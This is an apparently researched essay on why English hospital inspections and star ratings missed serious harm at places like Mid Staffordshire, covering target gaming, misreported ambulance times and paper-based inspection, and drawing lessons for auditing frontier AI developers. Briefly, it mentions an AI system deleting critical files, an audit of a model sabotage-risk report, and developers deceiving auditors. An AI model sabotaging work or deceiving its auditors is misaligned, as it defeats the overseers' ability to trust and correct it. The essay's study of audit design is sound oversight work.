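# Why hospital inspections missed serious harm, and what that implies for auditing AI developers

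## What inspections and audits are for, and how they can miss harm

In a hospital inspection, an outside body with the authority to do so judges a hospital against a standard. A national regulator does this work in England, while private accrediting organisations, which the hospitals pay, do much of it in the United States. Both systems exist because patients cannot judge for themselves whether a ward is safe, but inspectors in both have given acceptable ratings to hospitals where patients were being seriously harmed. Mid Staffordshire, in the English Midlands, is the best-known example. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016), a study of English healthcare regulation, reports that criticism over such failures led two successive chairs and a chief executive of the national regulator to resign by 2012.

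Six of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, said that auditing by its demanding definition did not yet exist. It counted among the first limited examples a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. (Three of the proposal's authors work at METR.) Hospitals have a much longer history of outside checks, and anyone who plans to rely on the new AI auditors has reason to ask how inspectors could examine a hospital and miss serious problems.

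### Inspection, audit, accreditation and rating

Writers often use the terms for these checks interchangeably. *Inspecting teams’ and organisations’ expectations regarding external inspections in health care*, a 2020 study, gives four names for much the same activity: external inspection, external review, supervision and audit. The useful distinctions are who controls the check and what it produces.

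Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey (2016), in *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, define an inspection as a process that a body outside the organisation starts and runs. In a third-party audit, people independent of an organisation check whether its claims are true and its practices meet a standard. The auditor may have no power over the organisation, and the organisation may choose and pay the auditor. Accreditation is a certificate from an outside body that an organisation meets a standard. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* describes it as external peer review, voluntary or mandatory, against pre-defined standards. Flodgren and colleagues point out that voluntary schemes systematically miss the organisations that would rather not be examined.

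A rating summarises an inspector's findings as a grade, such as a number of stars, that the public can read at a glance, but it leaves out much of the detail. For example, a single grade for an organisation with several hospitals is of little use to a patient deciding where to have a hip replaced.

Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make a check a third-party one. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish jointly, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. It classes checks that a consultant does on a company's behalf and under its control as "first-party" activities, the same category as a company checking itself.

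Testing a product is narrower than auditing the organisation behind it. A laboratory test can show that an infusion pump delivers the right dose, but not whether nurses on a busy ward set it correctly or whether anyone reads the reports of mistakes. The AI equivalent of the laboratory test is a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit of the company would also cover who decides that a model is safe enough to release, how well the company guards its models against theft, and whether staff follow its published rules.

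Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. An auditor could correctly find that a company's main public product has sound safeguards, even though an internal version with wider permissions has few. The company could also relax a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the test. In both cases the finding is accurate, but a reader who takes it as a verdict on the whole company would be wrong.

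### Frontier AI developers and the harms at issue

Frontier AI, in Brundage and colleagues' definition, means general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models or significantly extends what they can do; a firm that only builds someone else's model into its product does not count. The audits they propose would address four kinds of harm:

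- deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development;
- behaviour that neither developer nor user intended, such as a system deleting critical files;
- theft of models or data, or tampering with them;
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or the encouragement of self-harm.

They leave out slower changes to society, such as the decay of skills that people no longer practise. Some of the listed harms could occur without a public release, since a company may run its most capable models internally.

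### English hospitals and their regulators

The publicly funded National Health Service (NHS) runs most hospitals in England through NHS trusts, public bodies that each have a board and manage one or more hospitals. At the time of the English cases, the Department of Health, a government ministry, set the trusts' standards and targets, and ministers took the blame when something went wrong.

For most of the NHS's history, no regulator checked the quality of care. Doctors oversaw one another and answered only to their professional colleges. Beaussier and colleagues recount how a scandal over high death rates among infant heart patients at Bristol Royal Infirmary helped to end that arrangement. The Health Act of 1999 gave trust boards a legal duty of quality, and the government created the Commission for Health Improvement to enforce it. The commission reviewed trusts' internal quality procedures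 and published star ratings, but it had no formal power to impose sanctions.

A 2003 act replaced the Commission for Health Improvement with the Healthcare Commission, which had stronger enforcement powers and its own professional inspectors. It rated and inspected hospitals from 2004 to 2009. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) took over in 2009, under a 2008 act, and remains the regulator today. The CQC was responsible for almost 50,000 providers of health and social care, whereas the Commission for Health Improvement had monitored about 500 NHS organisations.

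The standards changed along with the regulators. The Healthcare Commission used 44, the CQC began with 16, and the government cut the number to 11 after the Mid Staffordshire inquiry. One official told Beaussier and colleagues that each reform forced the regulator to design its methods "basically from scratch".

### Information asymmetry

An inspected organisation knows far more about its own conduct than the inspector does, and it produces most of the evidence. Hospital staff write the patient notes, decide whether a fall or a drug error counts as an incident, and compile the figures that go to the regulator. Managers choose which documents to hand over and can often influence which employees the inspectors meet. Those employees may fear for their jobs if they speak freely. A regulator may even start from a self-declaration, the organisation's own statement that it complies.

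Inspections can miss harm even when hospitals report honestly. A board that has never counted its drug errors cannot report them, and figures for a whole trust can hide a bad unit if results elsewhere are good.

AI developers hold a similar advantage. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Where developers gave more access, they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Even an auditor with generous access faces what the proposal calls the completeness problem. Establishing that no other relevant document, training run or model exists is much harder than checking that a document is accurate.

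### Four ways to miss harm

Better access would have helped some hospital inspectors but not others. An outside check can miss harm in four ways, which call for different remedies.

Inspectors may look at a measure that is accurate but has little to do with harm. One official interviewed by Beaussier and colleagues was scathing about patient satisfaction as a test of quality, because the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of them, had been satisfied with his treatment. Targets make the problem worse when hospitals neglect whatever the targets leave out, as some did under the star ratings of 2001 to 2005.

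A trial in South African public hospitals, one of only two eligible studies found in a review by Flodgren and colleagues, suggests that compliance can improve much more than care does. Hospitals in an accreditation programme raised their average compliance score from 48% to 78% over two years, while the comparison hospitals stayed at 43%. Across eight indicators of the quality of care, the median effect was 2.4%, and only one indicator pointed to higher quality in the programme's hospitals. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, so the trial can't establish whether inspection improves care.

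Even a well-chosen measure fails if the organisation presents a false picture. An informant in Beaussier and colleagues' study described "the Queen Mother approach", in which hospitals rolled out the red carpet for inspectors and sent "people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". The Healthcare Commission's unannounced visits helped to counter this, but such visits would do less against altered records or staff who behave well whenever an outsider is present. Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, and Brundage and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. They propose four levels of audit and accept that the lower two would be less likely to detect deliberate deception than honest mistakes.

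In other cases someone had the evidence but nobody acted on it, so more documents or longer visits would not have solved the problem. A senior civil servant said of Mid Staffordshire that earlier reports, including some from the Healthcare Commission, had identified the problems, "but nobody really reacted". Regulators had reasons to hesitate. A fine takes money from a hospital that may already be short of it, and a threat to close the only hospital in a district is not credible. One regulator also described pressure from government, in the run-up to an election, to do nothing "noisy".

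Inspectors can also see a problem but lack the skill or time to understand it. The CQC at first relied on generalists, who often had no expertise in the service under review. Specialists struggle too, because bad care is often intermittent and visits are short. An official told Beaussier and colleagues that an inspector would have to be "very lucky" to spot it when present for 1% of the time, a figure meant as an illustration rather than a measurement. AI auditors face the same difficulty. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe typically lasts between a few weeks and a few months and concentrates on one system. These failures can also compound, since a generalist on a brief visit is easier to fool with a staged ward than a specialist who knows how a ward normally runs.

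### What a clean report is worth

Each of these failures reduces the share of serious problems that a check finds and someone acts on. A short calculation with invented figures shows how that affects the value of a clean report.

Suppose that 1,000 organisations are audited and 200 of them have a serious problem. The audit catches 40% of the problem cases, so it finds 80 and misses 120. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 800 sound organisations, which means it flags 40 and passes 760. The audit therefore produces 880 clean reports, of which 120 are wrong. The table compares this audit with one that catches 90% of the problem cases.

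| | Audit catches 40% | Audit catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problem, flagged | 80 | 180 |
| Serious problem, clean report | 120 | 20 |
| Sound, wrongly flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Sound, clean report | 760 | 760 |
| Share of clean reports that are wrong | 120 ÷ 880 = about 14% | 20 ÷ 780 = about 3% |

Without any audit, an organisation picked at random has a 20% chance of a serious problem. The weaker audit lowers that only to 14%, yet many readers will take its report as a guarantee. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap". The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors are asked to do much less than that. The result is false reassurance, which means more confidence than the examination can justify.

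The same arithmetic works for any figures. If *p* is the share of organisations with a serious problem, *c* the share of those that the audit catches and *f* the share of sound organisations that it wrongly flags, then the share of clean reports that are wrong is

*p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The reliability of a clean report depends on how common serious problems are, as well as on the audit's catch rate. If only 5% of the organisations had a serious problem, the weak audit would miss 30 of them and issue about 933 clean reports, so about 3% of the clean reports would again be wrong. Someone who sees only a clean report cannot tell whether it came from a good audit or from a weak audit of a mostly sound industry.

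When serious problems are rare, false alarms can also take up much of inspectors' time. If 10 of 1,000 organisations had a serious problem, an audit that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Regulators with few inspectors then have a reason to raise the threshold for an alarm, which means missing more real cases.

A second audit helps to the extent that its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. In the original example, if two independent audits each caught 40% of the 200 problem cases, 72 cases would escape both, and about 9% of the organisations with two clean reports would have a serious problem. If both auditors work from the same incomplete records, the second will tend to miss what the first missed, and that share will stay near 14%.

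## English hospital star ratings and waiting-time targets, 2001 to 2005

From 2001 to 2005, English hospital trusts received an annual grade of zero to three stars. Much of the data behind the grades came from the trusts themselves. The government mainly wanted to shorten waits for treatment, which had been a problem for about 40 years.

The Department of Health published the first ratings, for acute hospitals, in 2001. The ratings were extended to ambulance services in 2002 and to all other types of trust in 2003, when the Commission for Health Improvement took them over. The Healthcare Commission published the last two sets.

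Each rating drew on about 50 measures. A few were "key targets", which for hospitals were mostly about waiting times. The rest went into a "balanced scorecard" that counted for less. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) shows how much one key target could affect a rating. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. A service that reached 65% to 74% in that time received two penalty points. One that reached less than 65% received six, which was enough for a rating of zero stars however well it did on other measures.

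Chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad rating. In the first year, 12 hospitals received no stars. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives soon lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control.

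The government also tightened the hospital targets on a timetable it announced in advance. The maximum wait for admission was to be 18 months by March 2001, falling in steps to six months by December 2005. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet economic planning. Gwyn Bevan had helped develop the ratings as a director at the Commission for Health Improvement.

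### Judging the whole by a measured part

No government can measure everything a hospital does, so one that governs by targets has to treat the part it measures as if it represented the whole. Bevan and Hood call this synecdoche. Their analysis starts with the work that the government regards as a priority, which means leaving out work that it already gives less weight. A few indicators of the priority work are "dials", which give a reliable reading. Many more are "tin openers", which give a reason to investigate but are not conclusive. The rest of the priority work has no usable data.

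Waiting time seems to measure a hospital's performance directly. A crude death rate can only suggest where to investigate, because a high rate may mean bad care or only that the hospital treats sicker patients. In the early 2000s, the government had no usable measure for much of the quality of clinical care. Targets could therefore work only if the unmeasured and low-priority work did not matter much, or if hospitals maintained standards in that work without pressure.

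The ratings did not meet that condition. Bevan and Hood point out that a three-star trust could have a scandalously poor clinical service, and a zero-star trust could have an excellent one. The hospital at Bristol would not have lost a star over the deaths of its infant heart patients. Bevan and Hood also cite a 2004 study by Rowan and colleagues, which found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

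### Goodhart's law and the forms of gaming

Even an accurate measure may become unreliable once people's jobs depend on the result. The economist Charles Goodhart drew this lesson from the British government's failed attempt in the 1980s to control inflation through targets for the money supply. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control, because the people who produce the data change their behaviour. Scores on AI benchmarks are open to the same problem. Harold Shipman, the family doctor who murdered his patients, is an extreme case. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988, but Bevan and Hood argue that he would probably have kept his killings below the threshold for an alarm if he had known it.

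Gaming means meeting a target while defeating its purpose, or letting unmeasured work get worse to meet the target. Bevan and Hood describe three forms of gaming, all known from Soviet industry.

A ratchet effect arises when this year's results determine next year's target, which gives managers who expect to stay in post a reason to hold back. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet factory director would fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%. Researchers found ratchet effects in NHS cost targets during the 1990s.

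A threshold effect occurs when results crowd around a target because organisations below it try harder and those above it can let their performance slip. English ambulance services aimed to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but no more than that. Some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where an ambulance can reach more people in that time, to the detriment of rural patients.

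Output distortion means meeting a target by letting something it does not measure get worse. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that 25 patients had lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher. Critics use the term "target culture" for cases like this, where meeting a target displaces its purpose.

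Fixing one form of gaming can make another worse. A government can discourage strong performers from slipping back by basing each organisation's target on its own past results, but this creates a ratchet effect, in which organisations limit their improvement to avoid a harder target the next year. A single national target removes that incentive, but strong performers can then slip back again and crowd around the target.

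### What a regulator learns from a target met

How much gaming goes on depends on who runs the services, and Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of provider. "Saints" volunteer their failures. St George's, a London trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. "Honest triers" neither advertise their failures nor hide them. Bristol, for example, did not try to conceal its death rates. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. When family doctors had to see patients within two days, for example, many patients could no longer book more than 48 hours ahead. "Rational maniacs", such as Shipman, reject the goals altogether and manipulate data to conceal their actions.

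Targets can work tolerably well if most providers are saints or honest triers and stay that way. But an honest hospital may receive fewer stars than a rival that games the targets, and its managers will notice. Bevan and Hood expect some of these managers to start gaming too.

The regulator does not know which type of provider it is dealing with. When a hospital reports that it has met its targets, any of these could be true:

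- The hospital is performing well throughout, including in work that nobody measures.
- It is performing well where there are measures, but has let other work fall to an unacceptable standard.
- Its figures are accurate, but it has met the targets in a way that defeats their purpose.
- It has missed the targets and hidden the fact, by exploiting vague definitions or inventing data.

Auditing the figures might expose invented data, but it would not have helped the eye patients, because the hospital did see its new patients on time.

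### Waiting times in England and the rest of the UK

Reported waits fell sharply in England. In 2002, 23% of emergency department patients spent more than four hours there; by the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were coming. Bevan and Hood report that at the end of March 2003, virtually no patients in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those three countries had taken charge of their own health services in 1999. They also set targets, but published no star ratings and rarely punished failure.

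The contrast in ambulance services was just as marked. Three English services met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, before the ratings covered them, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales had the same target, but its rate of eight-minute responses stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004, according to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). The Welsh authorities responded by lowering the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed both. These failures may have led to deaths, since the official case for the eight-minute target was that meeting it could save as many as 1,800 people under 75 with heart attacks each year.

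A simple comparison of countries cannot show that the ratings caused the difference, because English hospitals also received large increases in funding. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) addressed this by comparing the change in England with the change in Scotland over the same years, which cancels out any trend common to both. Relative to Scotland, the number of English patients waiting more than six months fell by about 20%, and the number waiting more than 12 months fell by about 60%.

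A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), measured how long treated patients had waited. The policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only the slowest tenth of cases exceed, by 55 days. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, so they had not shortened the queue by turning people away. The reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for spending and staffing.

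It is less clear which part of the regime caused the improvement. Bevan and Hamblin credit public embarrassment, and cite an experiment in Wisconsin in which Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared three groups of hospitals. The public could read a report on the first group's results, only managers saw the report on the second, and the third group received no report. The hospitals with published results made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though their managers did not expect the hospitals to lose patients, and the hospitals did not lose any. But English managers also faced dismissal, and Bevan and Hamblin accept that nobody has separated the effect of that threat from the effect of embarrassment.

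Scotland later matched England's performance after it strengthened accountability for its own targets, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of Bevan's research. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) describes the four UK countries' figures as increasingly hard to compare, which would make it difficult to repeat the comparison now. It also reports that the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven main waiting-time targets, and argues that targets should reflect how much care the service can provide.

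### Evidence of gaming

The clearest evidence comes from ambulance records. If a service records its response times honestly, the number of calls at each response time falls fairly smoothly after the peak, with no jump at eight minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement found charts with a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it. Staff had "corrected" times slightly over eight minutes to bring them under the limit. Bevan and Hamblin report that this had happened in about a third of English services. The spikes at every minute in one chart were innocent, because staff were entering many of the times by hand and rounding them.

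These corrections account for only part of the improvement. The commission estimated that even the largest raised a service's score by at most 6%, whereas performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin were more worried about definitions. Services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some were also vague about when timing began. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose or changed a call's category to suit the response time, though the commission found hard evidence of this only once. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and the share reached within eight minutes hardly improved.

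To meet the four-hour emergency target, some hospitals drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations for the period when the government was measuring. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients were through the emergency department in four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were.

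Departures also bunched just before the four-hour mark. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes a large national spike in 2007–08, although some trusts had no last-minute rush. A spike alone does not prove that anyone altered a record, since staff may have hurried patients through before the deadline. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, a study of a similar six-hour limit, used a test that better distinguishes the two. Of the patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should have a stay of exactly 360. A much higher share suggests that staff were recording the target instead of the actual time.

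Trusts could also manipulate their waiting lists. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported in 2001 that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the cases became known only after pressure from outsiders. In 2002 the Audit Commission, another public auditor, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

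Bevan and Hood conclude from these studies that between 7% and 33% of organisations were gaming, depending on the target. That range is only a rough guide, because nobody audited the data systematically and most of the evidence surfaced by chance. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing the "audit hole". They add that a suspicious observer might think ministers preferred not to look, since the reported improvements reflected well on them too.

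### Whether gaming outweighed the gains

Later researchers looked for the damage across whole populations of hospitals and mostly did not find it. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour target at all 155 English hospital trusts. They found that waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any side effect that critics had predicted. Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals had neglected emergency patients or treated patients close to the time limit ahead of urgent cases. The death rate within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack, which averaged 15.8%, fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland.

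Propper and colleagues found that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could suspend patients whom it judged unready for treatment, which paused their recorded waiting time, or remove patients from the list altogether. For each extra percentage point of a hospital's list that was about to breach the target, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by nearly 3%. Propper and colleagues doubt that this did much harm, but they acknowledge that their measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, which excludes anyone who dropped off the list and never had the operation.

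The four-hour target may have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimate in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that it shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them, though a sceptic who saw them admitting patients shortly before the deadline might well have called it gaming. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the risk of death in the year after a visit fell from 9% to 8.7%, or around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

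These results are compatible with Bevan and Hood's. An average across 155 trusts can improve while one eye clinic lets 25 people go blind, and a study of death rates does not measure blindness. The population studies are good evidence that the targets did more good than harm on the outcomes the studies measured, but they are little help to a regulator judging a particular hospital that has met its targets.

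The form of a target also seems to affect how people respond to it. Propper and colleagues found no crowding of waits just below the maximum. They note that it would have done a hospital little good, because the limit fell each year and a patient left waiting until just under it would breach the next year's. *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* (Quinn, Bird and Lilford, 2024) examined a fixed target, that 85% of cancer patients should start treatment within 62 days of referral. Trusts' results bunched at 85% in every year from 2010–11 to 2022–23. For two other cancer targets, the evidence of bunching was significant in only three of the 13 years. The 62-day target was harder to meet and gave hospitals more points at which to intervene.

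### Remedies

Bevan and Hood proposed keeping targets but making them less predictable. A hospital that knows exactly what the regulator will measure, and when, can prepare for that and nothing else. A regulator could instead publish its procedures in advance and its detailed measures only afterwards, much as drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed will trigger them.

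They also wanted someone to fill the audit hole by checking performance data routinely, and more face-to-face scrutiny, including random visits. Staff in Bristol's heart unit were distressed by what was happening there, and a visitor might have noticed this even though it was not apparent from the statistics alone. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia supports the idea, finding that inspectors rarely completed a visit without a useful tip-off from staff.

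Bevan and Hamblin add that a regulator should check whether meeting a target produces the intended result. If ambulances really are arriving sooner, paramedics should be restarting more hearts after cardiac arrest. If paramedics are not, someone should ask how the service achieved its times.

The sources agree less about penalties. The Health Foundation's *On targets* urges policymakers to rely less on them and do more to help local services improve. Bevan and Hamblin argue, in effect, that organisations will ignore a system that gives them no reason to game it, so the system has to be designed to resist gaming. LSE's summary recommends tough sanctions only for measures that are accurate and hard to manipulate. One of its examples is ambulance response times, which is hard to reconcile with the altered records at a third of ambulance services.

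Exposure did not stop the gaming either. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of the 31 English ambulance trusts had misreported response times. Control-room staff at one of them, Wiltshire, changed the recorded times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The Commission for Health Improvement had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

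By then the Healthcare Commission was replacing the star ratings. Its new system relied on hospitals' self-assessments and existing data, with fewer site visits. Bevan and Hood warned that this would make gaming harder to discover.

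## How Mid Staffordshire hospital passed its annual checks

Between 2005 and 2008, many patients at Stafford Hospital received appalling care while the trust that ran it, Mid Staffordshire, kept passing its annual checks. Whitfield reported in *Quality street* (2009) that patients on some wards were left unattended and in pain, without medication, food or water. When Francis published the findings of his second inquiry, he said that hundreds of people had suffered unnecessarily.

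Robert Francis, a senior barrister, chaired both inquiries that followed. In the first, he heard from patients and their families. The second, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), examined why the many bodies overseeing the hospital had not stopped the harm. Francis blamed the trust's board above all. It had tolerated poor care while concentrating on waiting-time targets, its budget and winning foundation trust status, which gives a hospital more independence from government. But he also concluded that the regulators and health authorities had failed in their most basic duty, to protect patients.

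### The Annual Health Check

In 2005–06, the Healthcare Commission replaced the star ratings with the Annual Health Check. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked. Each trust's board first declared publicly whether the trust complied with each of a set of "core standards". The commission then compared these declarations with other information to find trusts that might be failing without admitting it. Finally, it inspected the trusts that looked most at risk, along with some chosen at random.

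The core standards were the minimum that the Department of Health expected of every trust. There were 44 of them, grouped under 24 numbered headings. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry found that a board had only to enter "compliance" or "non-compliance" for each standard, with no room for comment. Local bodies could add remarks, which the trust had to publish unedited.

For the cross-check in 2006–07, the commission had 1,267 items of data from more than 60 sources, including death rates, surveys of patients and staff, and comments from local groups. Its analysts scored how far each result was from what they expected, then combined the scores to estimate the risk of a false declaration. For some standards they had little or no relevant data. The commission visited the tenth of trusts with the highest estimated risk and another tenth chosen at random.

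Many of the standards required only that a trust have "systems in place". In 2004, before the government published the standards, Sir Ian Kennedy, the commission's chair, objected that a hospital should reduce the risk of infection, not merely have a system for doing so. He also asked the department to delete a sentence telling the public that the standards would assure them of safe services, because "aberrant but as yet undetected behaviour may be taking place". The department kept the sentence and most of the wording about systems.

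One standard required trusts to have systems for telling patients how to complain. In 2005–06, only 22 of 570 trusts declared that they fell short of it. Marcia Fry, a senior official at the commission, told Francis that many trusts knew they were poor at this but read the standard literally and declared that they met it. Their declarations may have been true, but the commission could learn little from them about what happened to patients with complaints.

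### Inspection on paper

On each visit, the commission normally tested five standards, choosing those where the data suggested a problem. Inspectors did not have to visit a ward. Robert Cleary, who had run these assessments, told Francis that to check staff training, inspectors would ask for the training programme, a list of who had attended, and evidence that managers knew the course was adequate. They would not talk to the nurses who had taken it.

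The commission's judgement could therefore depend more on a trust's paperwork than on conditions in its hospitals. The South Staffordshire primary care trust, a local NHS body, took the commission's staff to see a hospital that it had rebuilt to meet the standards. But the trust could not produce the right documents, so the commission judged it non-compliant in the same round in which it passed Mid Staffordshire. The South Staffordshire trust received a "weak" rating for quality in 2007.

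The commission discouraged its local assessors from visiting NHS wards, although it expected them to make unannounced visits to private hospital wards. Shelagh Hawkins, the assessor responsible for Mid Staffordshire, said colleagues often edited her reports. She felt they did so because they found the reports "too clinically probing".

### The odds of catching a false declaration

Even these visits turned up many false declarations. In 2005–06 they led the commission to downgrade 55 of the 570 trusts, which was nearly half of those it visited if it kept to its plan of visiting one in five. In 2006–07 it made 85 visits and found 17 declarations at least partly wrong. Four of the 17 came from trusts chosen at random, which the data had not flagged as especially risky.

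Targeted inspections found twice as much non-compliance as random ones in the first year and three times as much in the second, according to *Automated Risk Detection*, by Blunt, Chitnis and Roberts, who all worked for the commission. The comparison is a fair test of the targeting but not of the inspections themselves, because both groups of trusts had the same kind of visit. A problem that did not show up on paper would be missing from both groups' results.

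A false declaration could easily go undetected. Suppose a trust outside the high-risk group wrongly declared compliance with one of the 44 standards. The random visits went to a tenth of all trusts, drawn from the nine-tenths outside that group, so this trust had a one-in-nine chance of a visit. If the assessors had picked five standards at random, a visit would have had a 5-in-44 chance of testing the false declaration. The combined chance would have been about 1.3% a year, or about 2.3% counting the 24 headings instead of the 44 standards. The table repeats the calculation for trusts with more false declarations.

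| False declarations among the 44 | Chance that a visit tests at least one | Yearly chance for a trust outside the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 47% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 74% | 8.3% |

Real assessors should have done better than the calculation suggests, because they chose the standards that looked most doubtful and could test more if they found a problem. But the calculation assumes that they recognised every false declaration they tested, and a trust could pass with a false declaration if its documents were in order.

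### The case for light inspection

The commission had reasons for inspecting so little. Its predecessor, the Commission for Health Improvement, had visited trusts more often, and trust chief executives complained that the visits left them little time for anything else. Sir Liam Donaldson, then the government's chief medical officer, said these complaints were largely why the government abolished that body, though Kennedy thought ministers had found it too independent. In 2005, Philip Hampton's review for the Treasury urged all regulators to inspect in proportion to risk. The commission drew up 472 prompts to help boards judge their own compliance, but dropped them after managers objected that the prompts would become targets.

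The commission also had a practical reason to make few visits. It had to check some 40 standards at 400 to 500 organisations, which meant about 20,000 possible breaches. Kennedy told Francis that patients and NHS staff have a million contacts every 36 hours, and that "half the National Health Service" would have to look at the other half to follow them all through visits. A regulator with limited staff might reasonably prefer a few thorough visits to many superficial ones, but the visits the commission made under this policy were not thorough.

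The system also gave boards some reason to be honest. A trust that admitted falling short was less likely to be visited, and one that made a false declaration lost points. Some boards took this seriously. Una O'Brien, a former manager at a large London hospital trust, recalled that her board made staff justify every claim before it would sign. When the commission surveyed 220 trusts about the system's second year, 93% said it had improved patient care, although the respondents were the organisations under inspection, not their patients.

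Francis accepted that a national regulator could check only a small share of the declarations directly. But he objected that self-declaration works only if boards are competent and honest, and that regulators would be unnecessary if boards could be relied on to be both.

### Warnings from 2002 to early 2007

In January 2002 the Commission for Health Improvement published a highly critical review of how Mid Staffordshire managed the quality of its care. The trust still received three stars in 2003. It dropped to zero stars in 2004, apparently because it had failed to submit data. When the Healthcare Commission began its cross-checks in 2005–06, it left out all reviews of this kind because critics said the findings were too old to be relevant.

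Hawkins repeatedly found problems in 2006. In March, a former member of the local patients' forum complained about dirt in the emergency department, and Hawkins went to look. She found blood-stained chairs, peeling wallpaper and surfaces that staff could not clean. The trust's chief executive, Martin Yeates, told her that the board had approved a plan for improvements.

That spring the commission asked the trust for eight documents about its services for children, and received three. Hawkins then learned that only one person at the trust had the formal qualification in life support for children. She was shocked, but Yeates assured her that many other staff had equivalent training. She told her manager, but the commission did nothing further because it had no evidence that a child had died or been seriously harmed. Francis called this "wholly unacceptable", since it meant waiting for a tragedy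 before taking the risk seriously.

In June, auditors the trust had hired to help with the children's review told the commission that governance there was "non-existent". In July, Hawkins recorded that another outside audit was "damning". The audit contradicted what the board had declared only months earlier about managing clinical risks. Francis argued that this should have made the commission immediately question whether it could rely on any of the trust's declarations. But Hawkins was encouraged that the trust had commissioned the audit and appointed a new director of nursing. She had reported the problem, and Francis found no sign that her superiors asked her to do more. In October, the commission rated the trust "fair" for both quality and use of resources.

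In January 2007 Hawkins and a colleague visited the trust to check its compliance with a new hygiene code. The visit was a trial of the commission's method and did not include any wards. They asked whether the trust had an action plan and whether its directors understood their duties. Another commission official then wrote to Yeates that she was "reassured and indeed impressed".

The trust quoted her letter in its next declaration as evidence that it met the standards. The apparently positive inspection also helped to reassure a county council committee that had worried about cleanliness at the hospital. In July the commission's own assessors accepted the letter as part of the proof that the wards were clean. None of this added to what the January visit had found out about the wards. The patients' forum, which did visit them, reported that the emergency assessment unit had failed "all too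 frequently" to meet proper standards.

### The visit of July 2007

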